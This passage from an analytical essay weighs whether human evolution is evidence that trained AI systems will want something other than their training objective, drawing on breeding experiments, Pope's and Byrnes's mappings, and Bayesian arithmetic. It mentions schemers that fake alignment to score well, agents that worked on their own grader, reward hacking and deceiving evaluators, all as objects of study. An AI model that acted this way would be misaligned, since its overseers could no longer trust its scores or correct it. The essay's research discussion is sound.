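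The explanation based on ignorance about consequences applies in part to AI systems. For a short task with a clear test, a capable model can often predict what will score well, and training gives it far more attempts than any parent gets. Rayo and Robson's formula then implies that built-in tastes should have little weight, and that wanting only the objective is enough in the limiting case where the agent already knows everything it could learn from ancestral experience. Tasks whose results take months to appear are closer to the human case. Developers have few outcomes to train on, so they may reward intermediate signs of progress, and a model might come to want those signs.

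AI systems also have limited computation. A system that had to reason about its objective at every step would waste effort, so habits such as tidying code or agreeing with the user could serve the objective as hunger serves fitness. The economic models do not predict whether these habits would give way when the system sees a better route to the objective, as Deep Blue's piece scores did, or persist anyway, like a taste for dessert.

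Human ancestors had drives long before they had a broad understanding of human concepts. For a language model, the order is partly reversed. It gains this understanding by learning to predict text, before developers reward it for completing tasks. Having the understanding first should make it easier for training to attach motives to the right concept, though the model will also bring whatever tendencies it picked up from text.

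Developers often score an attempt at a task by comparing it with other attempts at the same task, much like Rayo and Becker's moving reference point. But the training program makes that comparison, so it doesn't show that the trained model has an internal reward with upper and lower limits. The problem of mimics applies more directly, because developers who judge only behaviour will reward a convincing display of a motive as much as the motive itself.

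### Understanding an objective and wanting it

Biologists who study inclusive fitness understand it better than anyone, but this understanding does not lead them to have unusually large families. The example of the animal and its food shows how this is possible. The animal's knowledge affects its decision through its estimates of *p* and *q*, while its motivation affects the decision through *y*. Learning corrected the estimate of *q* but did not change *y*. Only differences in reproduction over generations could have done that.

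Beliefs and motives are less separate in a language model than in humans, because gradient descent adjusts the parameters behind both at the same time. If acting on its understanding of the objective earned a model a better score than following its existing tendencies, training could strengthen the link between understanding and action. Human ancestors had no comparable link between understanding inclusive fitness and acting on it. This difference is the best reason to think that the human outcome might not recur in AI systems.

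But the link could form in more than one way. A model might come to want what the objective describes. It might instead want something else and use its understanding of the objective to score well, as Carlsmith's schemers do. *Thoughts About how RLHF* acknowledges this worry. Or the model might want the score itself. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which agents spent much of their effort on the system that graded them.

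An animal that doesn't know what selection favours can succeed only if its motives happen to produce roughly the right behaviour, so its success is some evidence about its motives. Once an agent understands what its trainers reward, it can score well with almost any motives, so developers can infer less from a high score about what it wants.

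## Is AI training like natural selection, like breeding or like learning within a lifetime?

The third premise of the evolution argument is that AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that gave humans their motives. Checking this requires a mapping between parts of the human case and parts of AI training. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* attacks the usual mapping, in which evolution corresponds to the loss function and a person to the trained model. Other writers compare AI developers to animal breeders, or training to what a single brain goes through between birth and adulthood. Each mapping leads to a different expectation about how far a trained system will diverge from its training objective.

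### A genome that builds a learner

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the usual comparison between natural selection and AI training leaves out learning within a lifetime. Selection changes which genomes are common. A genome builds a brain, the brain learns for decades, and most of what it has learned is lost when its owner dies. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that acts.

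Natural selection shapes the brain indirectly, through a genome too small to specify every connection. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and since each letter is one of four, it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. An adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion connections between them. Even if each connection needed only one bit, the genome would be about 16,000 times too small to specify them all. In contrast, gradient descent set every one of the 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020. Those parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

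Selection could therefore shape human motives only through things a genome can build, such as a sweet receptor, a pain system and rules for how the brain changes after a reward. It could not weaken a preference that one person had learned, even if the preference reduced that person's fitness. Training can do roughly that. For example, if a model flatters users and the score penalises flattery, gradient descent changes the parameters that produced the flattery. This removes one cause of divergence, but it doesn't help when the score fails to penalise the wrong goal, as in the maze with red doors. A large network also has the capacity to imitate good motives skilfully, a worry Yudkowsky and Soares raise in the supplement to their book.

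Pope also thinks the human case is a bad example of what happens after training. Engineers fear that a single finished system will behave well in the conditions of its training and badly elsewhere. The standard story treats humans as such a system, trained by evolution on the savannah and then released into a world with condoms and ice cream, although no individual lived in both environments. A child today tastes ice cream, the brain's reward system responds, and the child comes to want more. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern people come from different training runs on different data.

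Pope is right about individual people, but the environment of their reward system did change. Selection shaped that system when sugar was scarce, and it now trains children surrounded by sugar. The closest counterpart in AI is a scoring method that worked on one set of tasks and that developers then reuse on new tasks or on a more capable model. Developers do this often, especially when the score comes from a network trained to predict human ratings. So with Pope's correction, the human case still resembles a real AI failure, but a different one.

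### Random mutation and gradient descent

Selection works on random mutations, while gradient descent calculates which way to adjust a model's weights. This difference is a more familiar objection to the comparison, but it matters less than it seems.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple imitation of evolution. It adds a small random number to every parameter of a network, keeps the new version only if the loss is no higher, and repeats. About half of all tiny random changes raise the loss, so the procedure discards them. Among the rest, the sideways movements cancel out on average, leaving a movement straight down the slope. If each random number has standard deviation σ, the average movement per attempt is

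−(σ/√(2π)) ∇L/|∇L|

This is a gradient descent step with a fixed length of about 0.4σ. Any single run also wanders randomly around this average.

The equivalence is exact only in the limit of tiny mutations, and it doesn't make the two methods equally fast. In a network with 175 billion parameters, a typical mutation has a length of about 418,000σ, and only about a millionth of that length is useful movement. The proof also applies only to a single network mutating alone, and populations whose members exchange genes can behave differently.

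Engineers can reduce the waste by scoring many random variants and combining what they learn from them. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used such a method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to adjust all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. These models were less prone than models trained with standard reinforcement learning to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. If blind variation made systems diverge from their objective, one would expect the opposite. The cause is more likely to lie in what a process changes and what it scores.

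### What survives the learner's death

Pope mainly argues against Soares's forecast of a sharp left turn in AI abilities. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. If even one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches the next generation through culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope thinks human abilities rose so abruptly because people began to pass on what they learned, while most of what earlier animals learned was lost when they died.

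On this account, AI developers could reproduce the human jump only by giving an inner learner about a billion times more resources than the process that shapes it and leaving it unsupervised. The best-known two-level AI method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation. The figure of 100,000 is very rough because it assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection.

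A critic of Pope replied that animals never lost as much between generations as he claimed. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. If passing on learning was so valuable, and evolution had already found several ways to do it, it's odd that such a large gain was still available. The critic suggests that culture was a second process of selection, in which habits and ideas that spread well became common, and that this process happened to produce fire, symbolic language and specialised trades. Another reader answered that all these ways of passing things on are far weaker than speech, since an animal that copies a movement doesn't learn why it works. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that a lack of capacity held earlier animals back.

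The critic also notes that in every species except humans, selection kept brains mostly in line with fitness. If so, an inner learner does not usually diverge far from what the outer process selects for, and something about human culture or intelligence must have caused the divergence in our case. Anyone who defends the third premise then has to find something comparable in AI. One candidate is a model that reasons at length about a task while its parameters stay fixed. It can reach conclusions that no training step has checked, and if it leaves notes for later copies, some of those conclusions will persist after the task ends.

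### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, that natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training and animal breeding is a better one. His main reason is that people can deliberately shape AI training. If someone bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, Christiano thinks they would probably stay that way across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

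A later essay on the forum LessWrong uses this comparison to reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It argues that breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. Inclusive fitness is the wrong standard for judging dogs, since people bred them to behave well around humans. Most breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay expresses less confidence about a very intelligent dog, which might prefer to replace its owners with better ones.

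A famous breeding experiment partly supports Christiano's expectation. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. His team tested how pups reacted to a person who offered food and tried to touch them, then bred only the tamest, no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the project, reported in 1999 that the tamest class, foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. After 30 to 35 generations, the share was between 70% and 80%.

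The foxes also became known for floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, which nobody had selected for. Many biologists took this as evidence that selecting for tameness brings a package of other traits with it. Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and their colleagues disputed this in 2020. They traced the foxes back to Canadian fur farms, which had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found that white patches and some tameness were present before Belyaev started. This undermines the claim about the package of traits and the popular story that Belyaev tamed wild foxes, but not the finding that selecting for friendly behaviour increased it. It also shows how much a breeder depends on existing variation.

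### Hens and beetles

In other experiments, breeders got what they measured, but by means they might not have wanted. In *The Standard Analogy*, Zack Davis's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist points out that breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop produces aggressive hens that make their neighbours lay less.

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried a remedy in the 1980s by housing related hens together in cages and selecting or rejecting each cage as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Muir and his colleague James Craig later compared these birds with a commercial strain whose breeders had selected hens on individual performance. They kept both strains in cages of twelve and left the hens' beaks untrimmed. About 89% of the commercial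 hens died, compared with about 20% of Muir's. The two strains also had different ancestors, so the method of selection may not explain the whole gap.

Both programmes rewarded egg laying, but a hen can score higher than her cage-mates by laying more or by injuring them. Selecting whole cages removed the benefit of injuring cage-mates. According to *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. Muir created such conditions by scoring cages instead of individual hens. When several AI agents work together, developers face the same choice between scoring each agent separately and scoring the joint result.

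The other failure comes from an experiment on flour beetles that the biologist Michael Wade reported in 1976. Every 37 days he counted the adults in many small populations. In one set he started new populations from the largest old ones, and in another from the smallest. The two sets moved apart within three or four rounds, at times differing from the controls by more than 200%. In the controls, which Wade did not select for size, competition among individual beetles reduced the average population from over 200 adults to nearly 50 in nine rounds. Doomimir's point is that selecting for small populations produced insects that eat larvae, not insects that breed less, as someone might have hoped.

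The colour of tigers is another example often raised against breeding. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so a tiger can be bright orange without being easily spotted by its prey. Selection controlled only what deer could see and left the colour free to vary in a way obvious to humans. AI developers may likewise constrain only the behaviour they know how to measure. Bulldogs are a more direct warning, since their breeders could see the animals and had a clear target, yet produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

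These cases fit Simplicia's position better than Doomimir's. Simplicia accepts that breeding can surprise a breeder who has not thought carefully about what is being selected, but argues that careful breeders can predict and correct the results. Muir did so within a few generations, though he could see the problem by counting dead hens. If an AI learned to look friendly only to its evaluators, developers would have no equally clear sign that something was wrong.

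### Brain reward as the training signal

Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning within a lifetime. Learning changes the connections in a person's brain that produce their behaviour. People learn partly by predicting what they will sense next and partly from reward, such as the pleasure of eating or being praised. A language model similarly learns first by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning. Human learning also provides more evidence than evolution, which produced humans only once, because billions of people have learned values from different experiences and psychologists can study them as they learn. One writer gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting an AI's values and evolution about 4%, but later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning itself.

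If AI training is like learning within a lifetime, the training objective corresponds to the brain's reward, not to inclusive fitness. People do not always pursue that reward either. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a family member. Yet their values are closely connected to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without dogs, however powerful they become. If AI systems are similar, they may not want reward for its own sake, but their goals should be recognisable from their training.

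Drug addiction complicates this hopeful picture, because some people who discover a direct route to reward give up a great deal for it. Another problem is that a learner's values depend partly on what its brain is built to reward. A snake as intelligent as a human and raised in a human family would probably not end up with human values, because its brain would reward different things. Human children become kind partly because their reward system already responds to other people. An AI has only the scores its developers provide and whatever it picks up from human text. The text may help a lot, since *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that concepts a model learns early, such as honesty, are more likely to end up structuring its motives.

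### Engineers in evolution's place

Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, works out the lifetime comparison in more detail in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training and running a system, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained model. Evolution corresponds to the engineers, or more broadly to the field of AI research.

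Byrnes says the evolution analogy for building general AI holds only if an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, the outer search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to build general AI this way. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied flight and built one, rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines. Researchers have also designed learning algorithms themselves, leaving at most a few settings to automated search.

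Language models fit the evolution analogy better than Byrnes expected general AI to. People wrote the learning algorithm, but gradient descent found the methods a trained model uses, and the model can do long tasks with its parameters fixed. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3 learns in a sense as it processes a text, but considers this the wrong kind of learning for general AI. He expects very difficult inner alignment problems whether or not AI development resembles evolution, and doesn't know which path would be safer.

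If engineers take the place of evolution in the analogy, there are two possible gaps. The reward may fail to capture what the engineers want, and the trained system may come to want something other than the reward. Human evolution involved both gaps, since brain reward was only a rough guide to fitness and people don't simply pursue brain reward. A single measurement of how far human goals are from fitness combines the two, so we can't use it to estimate how large either gap would be in AI.

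A thought experiment from a later debate about these mappings shows that an intelligent designer can still fail to get the behavior it wants. A designer called Ev builds humans on the savannah and wants them to spread their genes. Ev plans carefully, gives them pain to prevent injury and pleasure in sweet food, tests the design and then leaves for 100,000 years. Ev returns to find people playing video games indoors, following astrology and taking drugs to suppress the hunger Ev gave them. Every drive had a sensible purpose, and Ev's mistake was to leave. Breeders and AI developers can stay and correct their work, so the example applies most to systems that act for long periods without correction.

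Selection could also return at the level of the research field, because developers copy successful models' training data, designs and methods, much as offspring inherit genes. AI systems also increasingly help design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree of designs that AI systems choose for their descendants. Fitness is not guaranteed to rise in this model, but if it has an upper limit and one further technical condition holds, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach. If deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's reproductive success beyond what its real ability would produce, the process favours both ability and deception.

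*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models populations of AI systems that pass on data, designs and training objectives. In its simulations, no single safeguard stopped deceptive beliefs from taking over without greatly reducing fitness, but a combination did much better. Both models assume that deception can be advantageous, so they are not evidence of how often it is. They show that even if each training run resembles a lifetime of learning, the choice of which AI systems to copy can resemble natural selection.

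### Sparse and dense feedback

Simplicia's best argument in Davis's dialogue is that AI training can provide much more feedback than natural selection does. Natural selection depends on little more than how many copies of each gene reach the next generation. A person makes millions of decisions in a lifetime but adds only a few surviving children to that count, and nothing marks which decisions were good. Many combinations of motives could have produced a similar number of children, so the motives people ended up with depended on accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers can give feedback on billions of specific examples, which rules out many more possible solutions.

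Pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, provides dense feedback. A passage of 10,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives about 10,000 scored predictions. Simplicia thinks the simplest result is a system that predicts text of the kind it was trained on, not one that secretly wants the world to become easier to predict. Doomimir replies that developers then immediately train the system with reinforcement learning.

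Feedback is often much sparser in that second phase. If a model writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and a checker marks only the final answer right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit of information for the whole attempt. On a problem it solves one time in a hundred, the average is about 0.08 bits. Training also credits everything the model did in a successful attempt, including shortcuts and lucky mistakes. This is much closer to how a parent who happens to have many children spreads their genes, whether or not those genes helped.

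Simplicia answers that reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned from human text, and that developers often penalise it for moving too far from that starting point. The penalty is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old one's. If the old model gave an answer one time in a million and the new one always gives it, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With a multiplier of 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, which is more than a reward of 1. If the old model gave the answer one time in a hundred, the penalty is only 0.46, which is less than the reward.

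The penalty therefore discourages strange behaviour far more than bad behaviour that is common in human writing, such as flattery or bluffing. Some developers of reasoning models leave it out so that training can change the model more.

Even dense feedback can't separate two goals that always agree during training, such as reaching doors and reaching red things in the maze. Adding one blue door would help distinguish them more than a million extra rewards in the same mazes. As Simplicia points out, developers can add that door, while natural selection couldn't test people with contraceptives in advance. But developers first have to think of the difference between the goals, then build a case where it changes the reward.

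### Which mapping fits which kind of training

No mapping fits AI training as a whole, and pretraining and reinforcement learning differ enough that they need separate comparisons.

| Feature | Pretraining | Closest mapping | Reinforcement learning | Closest mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The parameters of the network that will act | Learning within a lifetime | The same parameters | Learning within a lifetime |
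| How often feedback comes | At every token | Learning within a lifetime, through constant prediction | Often once per attempt | Natural selection or breeding |
| Whether a designer inspects and corrects | Developers filter the text but can't check what each passage teaches | Breeding, loosely | Developers change tasks and rewards when they notice bad behaviour | Breeding |
| What the system inherits | Code, data and methods from earlier models, but usually not their parameters | Natural selection combined with culture | Everything the pretrained network has learned | None, since no animal is born with its parent's trained brain |

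The third premise is therefore weakest for pretraining, where feedback is dense and directly changes the network that acts. It is stronger for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a single score is the only feedback on thousands of choices. Even there, developers can notice bad behaviour and change the reward, as Muir changed his cages. The comparison with natural selection therefore fits best where developers can't see what went wrong.

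## How much can a single case show?

Natural selection has produced one species that can understand inclusive fitness. Someone who accepts all three premises of the evolution argument therefore has one example from which to estimate how often AI training gives a system goals that differ from its training objective. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence, provides a rough answer.

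### One mismatch, three hypotheses

Suppose we start with three equally likely hypotheses: trained goals match the training objective 5% of the time ("rarely"), 50% of the time ("half the time") or 95% of the time ("almost always"). Then we observe one mismatch. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of a mismatch under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probability of a mismatch is 0.95 under "rarely", 0.5 under "half the time" and 0.05 under "almost always". Because the starting probabilities are equal, we can divide each of these numbers by their sum, 1.5, which gives about 63%, 33% and 3%.

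A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. For a single mismatch, the ratio is 19 for "rarely" against "almost always", but only 1.9 for "rarely" against "half the time". One mismatch therefore nearly refutes the most optimistic hypothesis but barely helps distinguish between the other two. Making "rarely" more than 95% likely would take five independent mismatches in a row.

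Three hypotheses are a crude simplification, but a continuous range gives a similar result. If every match rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first, one mismatch cuts the probability of a rate above 90% from 10% to 1%, but still leaves a 25% chance that goals match more often than not.

The calculation so far treats human evolution as a fair sample of whatever determines the goals of trained AI systems. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that it is, and that if it isn't, the probability of a mismatch in humans was 0.5 whichever hypothesis about AI is true. The probability of the mismatch under "rarely" is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635. Under the other two hypotheses it is 0.5 and 0.365.

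| | Before | After one mismatch, fully relevant | After one mismatch, 30% chance of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals match 5% of the time | 33% | 63% | 42% |
| Goals match 50% of the time | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Goals match 95% of the time | 33% | 3% | 24% |
| Chance that the next system's goals match | 50% | 23% | 42% |

The 30% figure for relevance is only an illustration, because nobody knows the right one. But any large doubt about the third premise turns "almost always" from a nearly refuted claim into a serious possibility.

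What someone concludes from a single case also depends on the probabilities they start with. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls human evolution "a single datapoint" that differs from AI in many important ways. He suspects that some people who worry about AI start with a probability of disaster near 50% and expect evidence to lower it, while others, including him, start low and expect arguments to raise it. Someone who starts with 80% on "almost always", 15% on "half the time" and 5% on "rarely" would fall to 25% on "almost always" if the human case were fully relevant. If it had only a 30% chance of being relevant, they would fall to 73%.

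Calling the human outcome a mismatch is also a judgement. Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts it as a success because there are so many people, and scoring it as a match would reverse the result to 3%, 33% and 63%. Sotala gave the essay on selection targets an alternative title that draws the opposite lesson from the same history, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. The case for a mismatch in what individuals want is much stronger than either writer allows. Still, any remaining doubt about the scoring moves all three results back towards a third, just as doubt about relevance does.

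### What counts as a case?

Hardly any of the world's more than eight billion people value inclusive fitness for its own sake. But they share nearly all their DNA and a single evolutionary history, so together they are closer to one observation than to billions. Once we know how one person's motives relate to fitness, we learn very little more from the next.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which comes up when they interview many pupils from the same school. If *n* observations have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as

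*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With eight billion people and a correlation of 0.9, the answer is 1.1. Even with a correlation of 0.5 it is only 2.

Separate desires seem more promising, but they are not fully independent cases because they share a cause. Sweet taste is much older than any human ambition and depends on different genes, so perhaps one desire could have become a desire for fitness while the others did not. But no human ancestor had a concept of fitness, so each of these desires had to be for something else. If ten desires had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would provide less evidence than two independent cases.

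Another way to enlarge the sample is to include other animals. *Biomimetic alignment* compares the relation between genes and animal brains in general with the future relation between people and superintelligent AI. Counting every species would give millions of cases, but many would add no evidence. Beetles, for example, cannot represent the goal of spreading their genes, so the probability that they would lack that desire was 1 under all three hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however many such species are included.

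We could instead ask whether animals behave in ways that spread their genes where they live. Most species would then count as matches, and the evidence would favour "almost always". Someone who wants to add animals to the sample has to choose the question first and then accept the answer, whatever it is.

The point about beetles also weakens the human case. Our ancestors couldn't have represented genetic fitness as a goal either, so their goals were almost certain to differ from it. But some humans have since learned what selection favoured and have not adopted it as their goal, which we could not have observed in any other animal.

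### The only general intelligence on record

When Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, he defended drawing lessons from human evolution even though it is a single case. He argued that it was the only case in which an optimising process had produced a mind able to reason about almost any subject, including the process that made it. AlphaGo can't understand its training objective, so it makes little sense to ask whether it understands the objective but wants something else. In his view, discarding the only relevant observation would leave nothing but intuition.

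This is a fair reason to use the human case, but it doesn't make it stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio between "rarely" and "half the time" is 1.9 whether or not anybody has other evidence. Being the first example of its kind also doesn't make the human case typical.

The defence is also weaker now because humans are no longer the only case. Language models now write software, answer questions in most academic fields and discuss their own training. Although they lack some human abilities, they are general in the sense that mattered to the argument. Engineers also know a model's training objective exactly and can repeat the training with one thing changed. In a discussion with Garfinkel, another alignment researcher recommended studying language models instead of humans for this reason. We know far more about a model's "ancestral environment" than about our own, and further training can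 simulate a new one.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how relevant the case is. At a 30% chance of relevance, the human mismatch favours "rarely" over "almost always" by a ratio of 1.74, compared with 19 for a fully relevant mismatch. More than five independent cases like the human one would be needed to provide as much evidence as a mismatch in one fully relevant AI system. A single fully relevant match would outweigh the human case, and the probabilities after both would be 5% for "rarely" and 55% for "almost always".

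AI systems aren't independent cases, because developers train them on much the same text with similar methods. Ten models from competing companies may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. It is also harder to establish a model's goals than a person's.

Defenders of the argument can also narrow the class of relevant cases again. *IABIED Book Review*, written for the forum LessWrong, explains the distinction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book between "before", when an AI is too weak to do much harm and developers can correct their mistakes, and "after", when it is strong enough that a failure is final. If only systems in the second group count, today's models are not relevant cases, while humans arguably are, because they can now defy natural selection with contraceptives. One reason for this restriction is that behaviour may well change once an agent has more options.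 But it reduces the sample to one again and excludes most of the evidence that could show whether that one case was unusual.

### Does the human case add anything?

Garfinkel has raised a more basic doubt about whether it is alarming, as writers usually suggest, that people don't care only about their genes. The post opens by warning that the argument may be a little sophistic. Suppose selection had instead produced people who cared only about preserving their genes. By analogy, we might expect training to produce AI systems that care only about preserving their parameter values. Such a system would have an obvious motive to resist its developers. If finding that people were like this would have been worse news, it seems backwards to treat what we actually find as bad news too.

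The puzzle depends on a mapping in which genes correspond to parameters. It mostly disappears under the evolution argument's own mapping, in which inclusive fitness corresponds to the training objective. If people wanted inclusive fitness, evolution would have instilled exactly the goal it selected for, which would reassure an engineer with a well-chosen objective.

In the discussion that followed, the researcher who recommended studying language models replied that selection and gradient descent require certain behaviour in certain situations rather than imposing goals, and that many goals fit those requirements. For example, if developers reward a system for truthful answers to questions they can check, they could end up with an honest system, or with one that lies when they can't check. The maze with red doors shows the same thing without any biology. The researcher thought that, for someone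 who had accepted this point, the human case was hardly evidence of anything, though it might help in arguing against someone who believed that the simplest goal is always the intended one.

Garfinkel agreed that the general point, that training can produce a mismatch, was a real reason for concern, and asked whether the human case gives us any additional reason. It gives us a little. The general point doesn't establish how often mismatches occur, which is all the three hypotheses disagree about, and human evolution is some evidence about that rate. If it has a 30% chance of being relevant, it lowers the expected chance of a match from 50% to about 42% for someone who starts out undecided.

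Garfinkel also suggested looking in more detail at how human motives carry over to new conditions, instead of stopping at the fact that people want things other than fitness. Garfinkel's example was violence. Random killing usually hurt a person's chances of reproducing, but killing sometimes helped, and on high estimates our average ancestor killed about 0.25 people. Most people today still find it very hard to kill and will give up a good deal to avoid it. This aversion can give way when the incentives are strong, a small minority barely feel it, and it is weaker when killing by drone strike than with a rock. Garfinkel gave this record a B-minus as a guide to whether rewarding non-violence would produce non-violent AI. The other researcher found it only slightly reassuring, because AI systems won't develop in anything like the human environment.

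This approach gets more out of the same history by showing where a motive holds and where it fails. Someone training an AI could look for the same three weaknesses. But the approach doesn't create a second case, because the aversion to killing and the sweet tooth belong to the same species.

### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope doubts that the human case should count even this much. In his analogy, engineers want to build cars that can carry far more than any existing prototype. Somebody warns that the new cars may burst into flames, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. The engineers find that "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and fitted armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Other car makers can learn practically nothing from those explosions, and it would be silly for them to add armour between the driver and the wheels. They may have to worry about fuel tanks in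 a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s record won't help them design a fuel tank.

The principle behind the example is that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts, even as an illustration, if we understand the mechanism that made something happen in human evolution and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development. Pope states this principle for the sudden rise in human abilities, then extends it to goals. On this account, learning within a lifetime made a wide gap between human values and fitness easy to predict, so the gap implies nothing about ordinary AI training.

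Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that this standard would rule out most reasoning from reference classes, or judging a new case by the record of similar ones, because past cases nearly always differ from the new one in some mechanism that we understand. He also disputed the car example. If a company that used landmines as hubcaps had come to dominate the market with the world's most functional cars, that would be worth knowing for anyone deciding how far to trust car makers. He also argued that if people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, it would seem crazy not to change our expectations about AI, so the fact that they didn't must be evidence too.

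In a rejoinder, Pope argued that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, just as the pattern of dust on a pillow is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear programme. How strongly the human outcome counts as evidence about AI depends on how probable that outcome would have been without any general tendency that AI training shares. Pope put that probability close to 1, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1 as well.

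Mowshowitz is right that if one outcome would be evidence, the opposite outcome must be too, but the two needn't be equally strong. Suppose humans had a 99.9% chance of ending up wanting something other than fitness if optimisation generally produces mismatches, and a 99% chance if only the peculiarities of evolution produce them. Finding that humans were devoted to fitness would then have been ten-to-one evidence against the general tendency. On the same numbers, the mismatch we actually see favours that tendency by a ratio of only 1.01, which is almost no evidence.

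Pope's principle also seems right when both of its conditions hold. If an insurer traces a series of fires to a faulty battery, it should ignore them when pricing cars without that battery. But if it only suspects the battery, it should still give the fires some weight. The causes of human motives are closer to the second case. Our ancestors' lack of any concept of fitness doesn't carry over to language models, but it may not have been the only cause. The effort of reasoning about a distant goal at every step may also have shaped human motives, and that partly carries over.

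The earlier arithmetic can take account of this. It gave a human mismatch a probability of 0.5 if the case is irrelevant to AI. If a mismatch was instead certain for reasons peculiar to evolution, the results become 39%, 33% and 28%. Observing the mismatch also lowers the probability that the case is relevant from 30% to 18%, because a mismatch was more likely if the case is irrelevant. The expected chance of a match is then about 45%, compared with 42% in the earlier calculation and 50% at the start. Pope's criticism therefore removes about two fifths of the small effect that remained.

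### The idea and the difficulty

In a short 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote that the evolution analogy is a fine way to give a lay reader the gist of AI training, or to show that a system in unfamiliar conditions won't automatically pursue what its developers trained it for. But he thought it a bad way to convey how difficult alignment is. He argued that AI developers will be trying to make systems that pursue the intended goals in new environments, whereas natural selection wasn't trying to make creatures that would maximise fitness in them. Developers can also watch a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour. They can shape individual systems more finely than selection could, partly see inside them, and train against a desire to gain power or replicate, which natural selection favoured.

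Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, objected that MacAskill had left out most of the book's argument. In Gillen's reading, the analogy supports only an early step, that even in a single training run, the link between the training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The conclusion about difficulty also needs the premises that some of these complications are hard to find and repair, and that some will appear only after a system has thought for a long time, corrected itself or built other AI systems. MacAskill's list describes what developers can do across a whole project, so it doesn't address the claim about a single run.

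A critic of Gillen replied that the book never carefully separates a single run from the wider process, and that few readers would take it that way. The complaint about the book is reasonable, but Gillen's version is the better argument and the one worth testing.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a similar defence. Bensinger uses evolution to illustrate how complicated the link can be between a training target and what a mind wants once it has become much smarter, a point that researchers could also reach from first principles. Bensinger does not argue that humans will fail to align AI because evolution failed to align humans. Engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, Bensinger agrees, but he expects the resulting patches to look convincing and fail under pressure. Tests are also limited, just as a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day can observe the general's loyalty at every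 stage and still not know what will happen on the first day that a coup could succeed.

Both defences rely on the human case less than *AGI Ruin* did. If the case only illustrates a point that stands without it, the book's near-certainty must come from something else. *IABIED Book Review* suggests that it comes from the book's view that acceptable goals are very rare among all the goals an AI could have. People can likewise be almost sure of losing a lottery without knowing which number will win. MacAskill replies that most directions in which you can fire a gun also miss the target, but you can't infer much from this about your chances when you are aiming. How well developers can aim depends on their tools, which we can't assess by studying human evolution.

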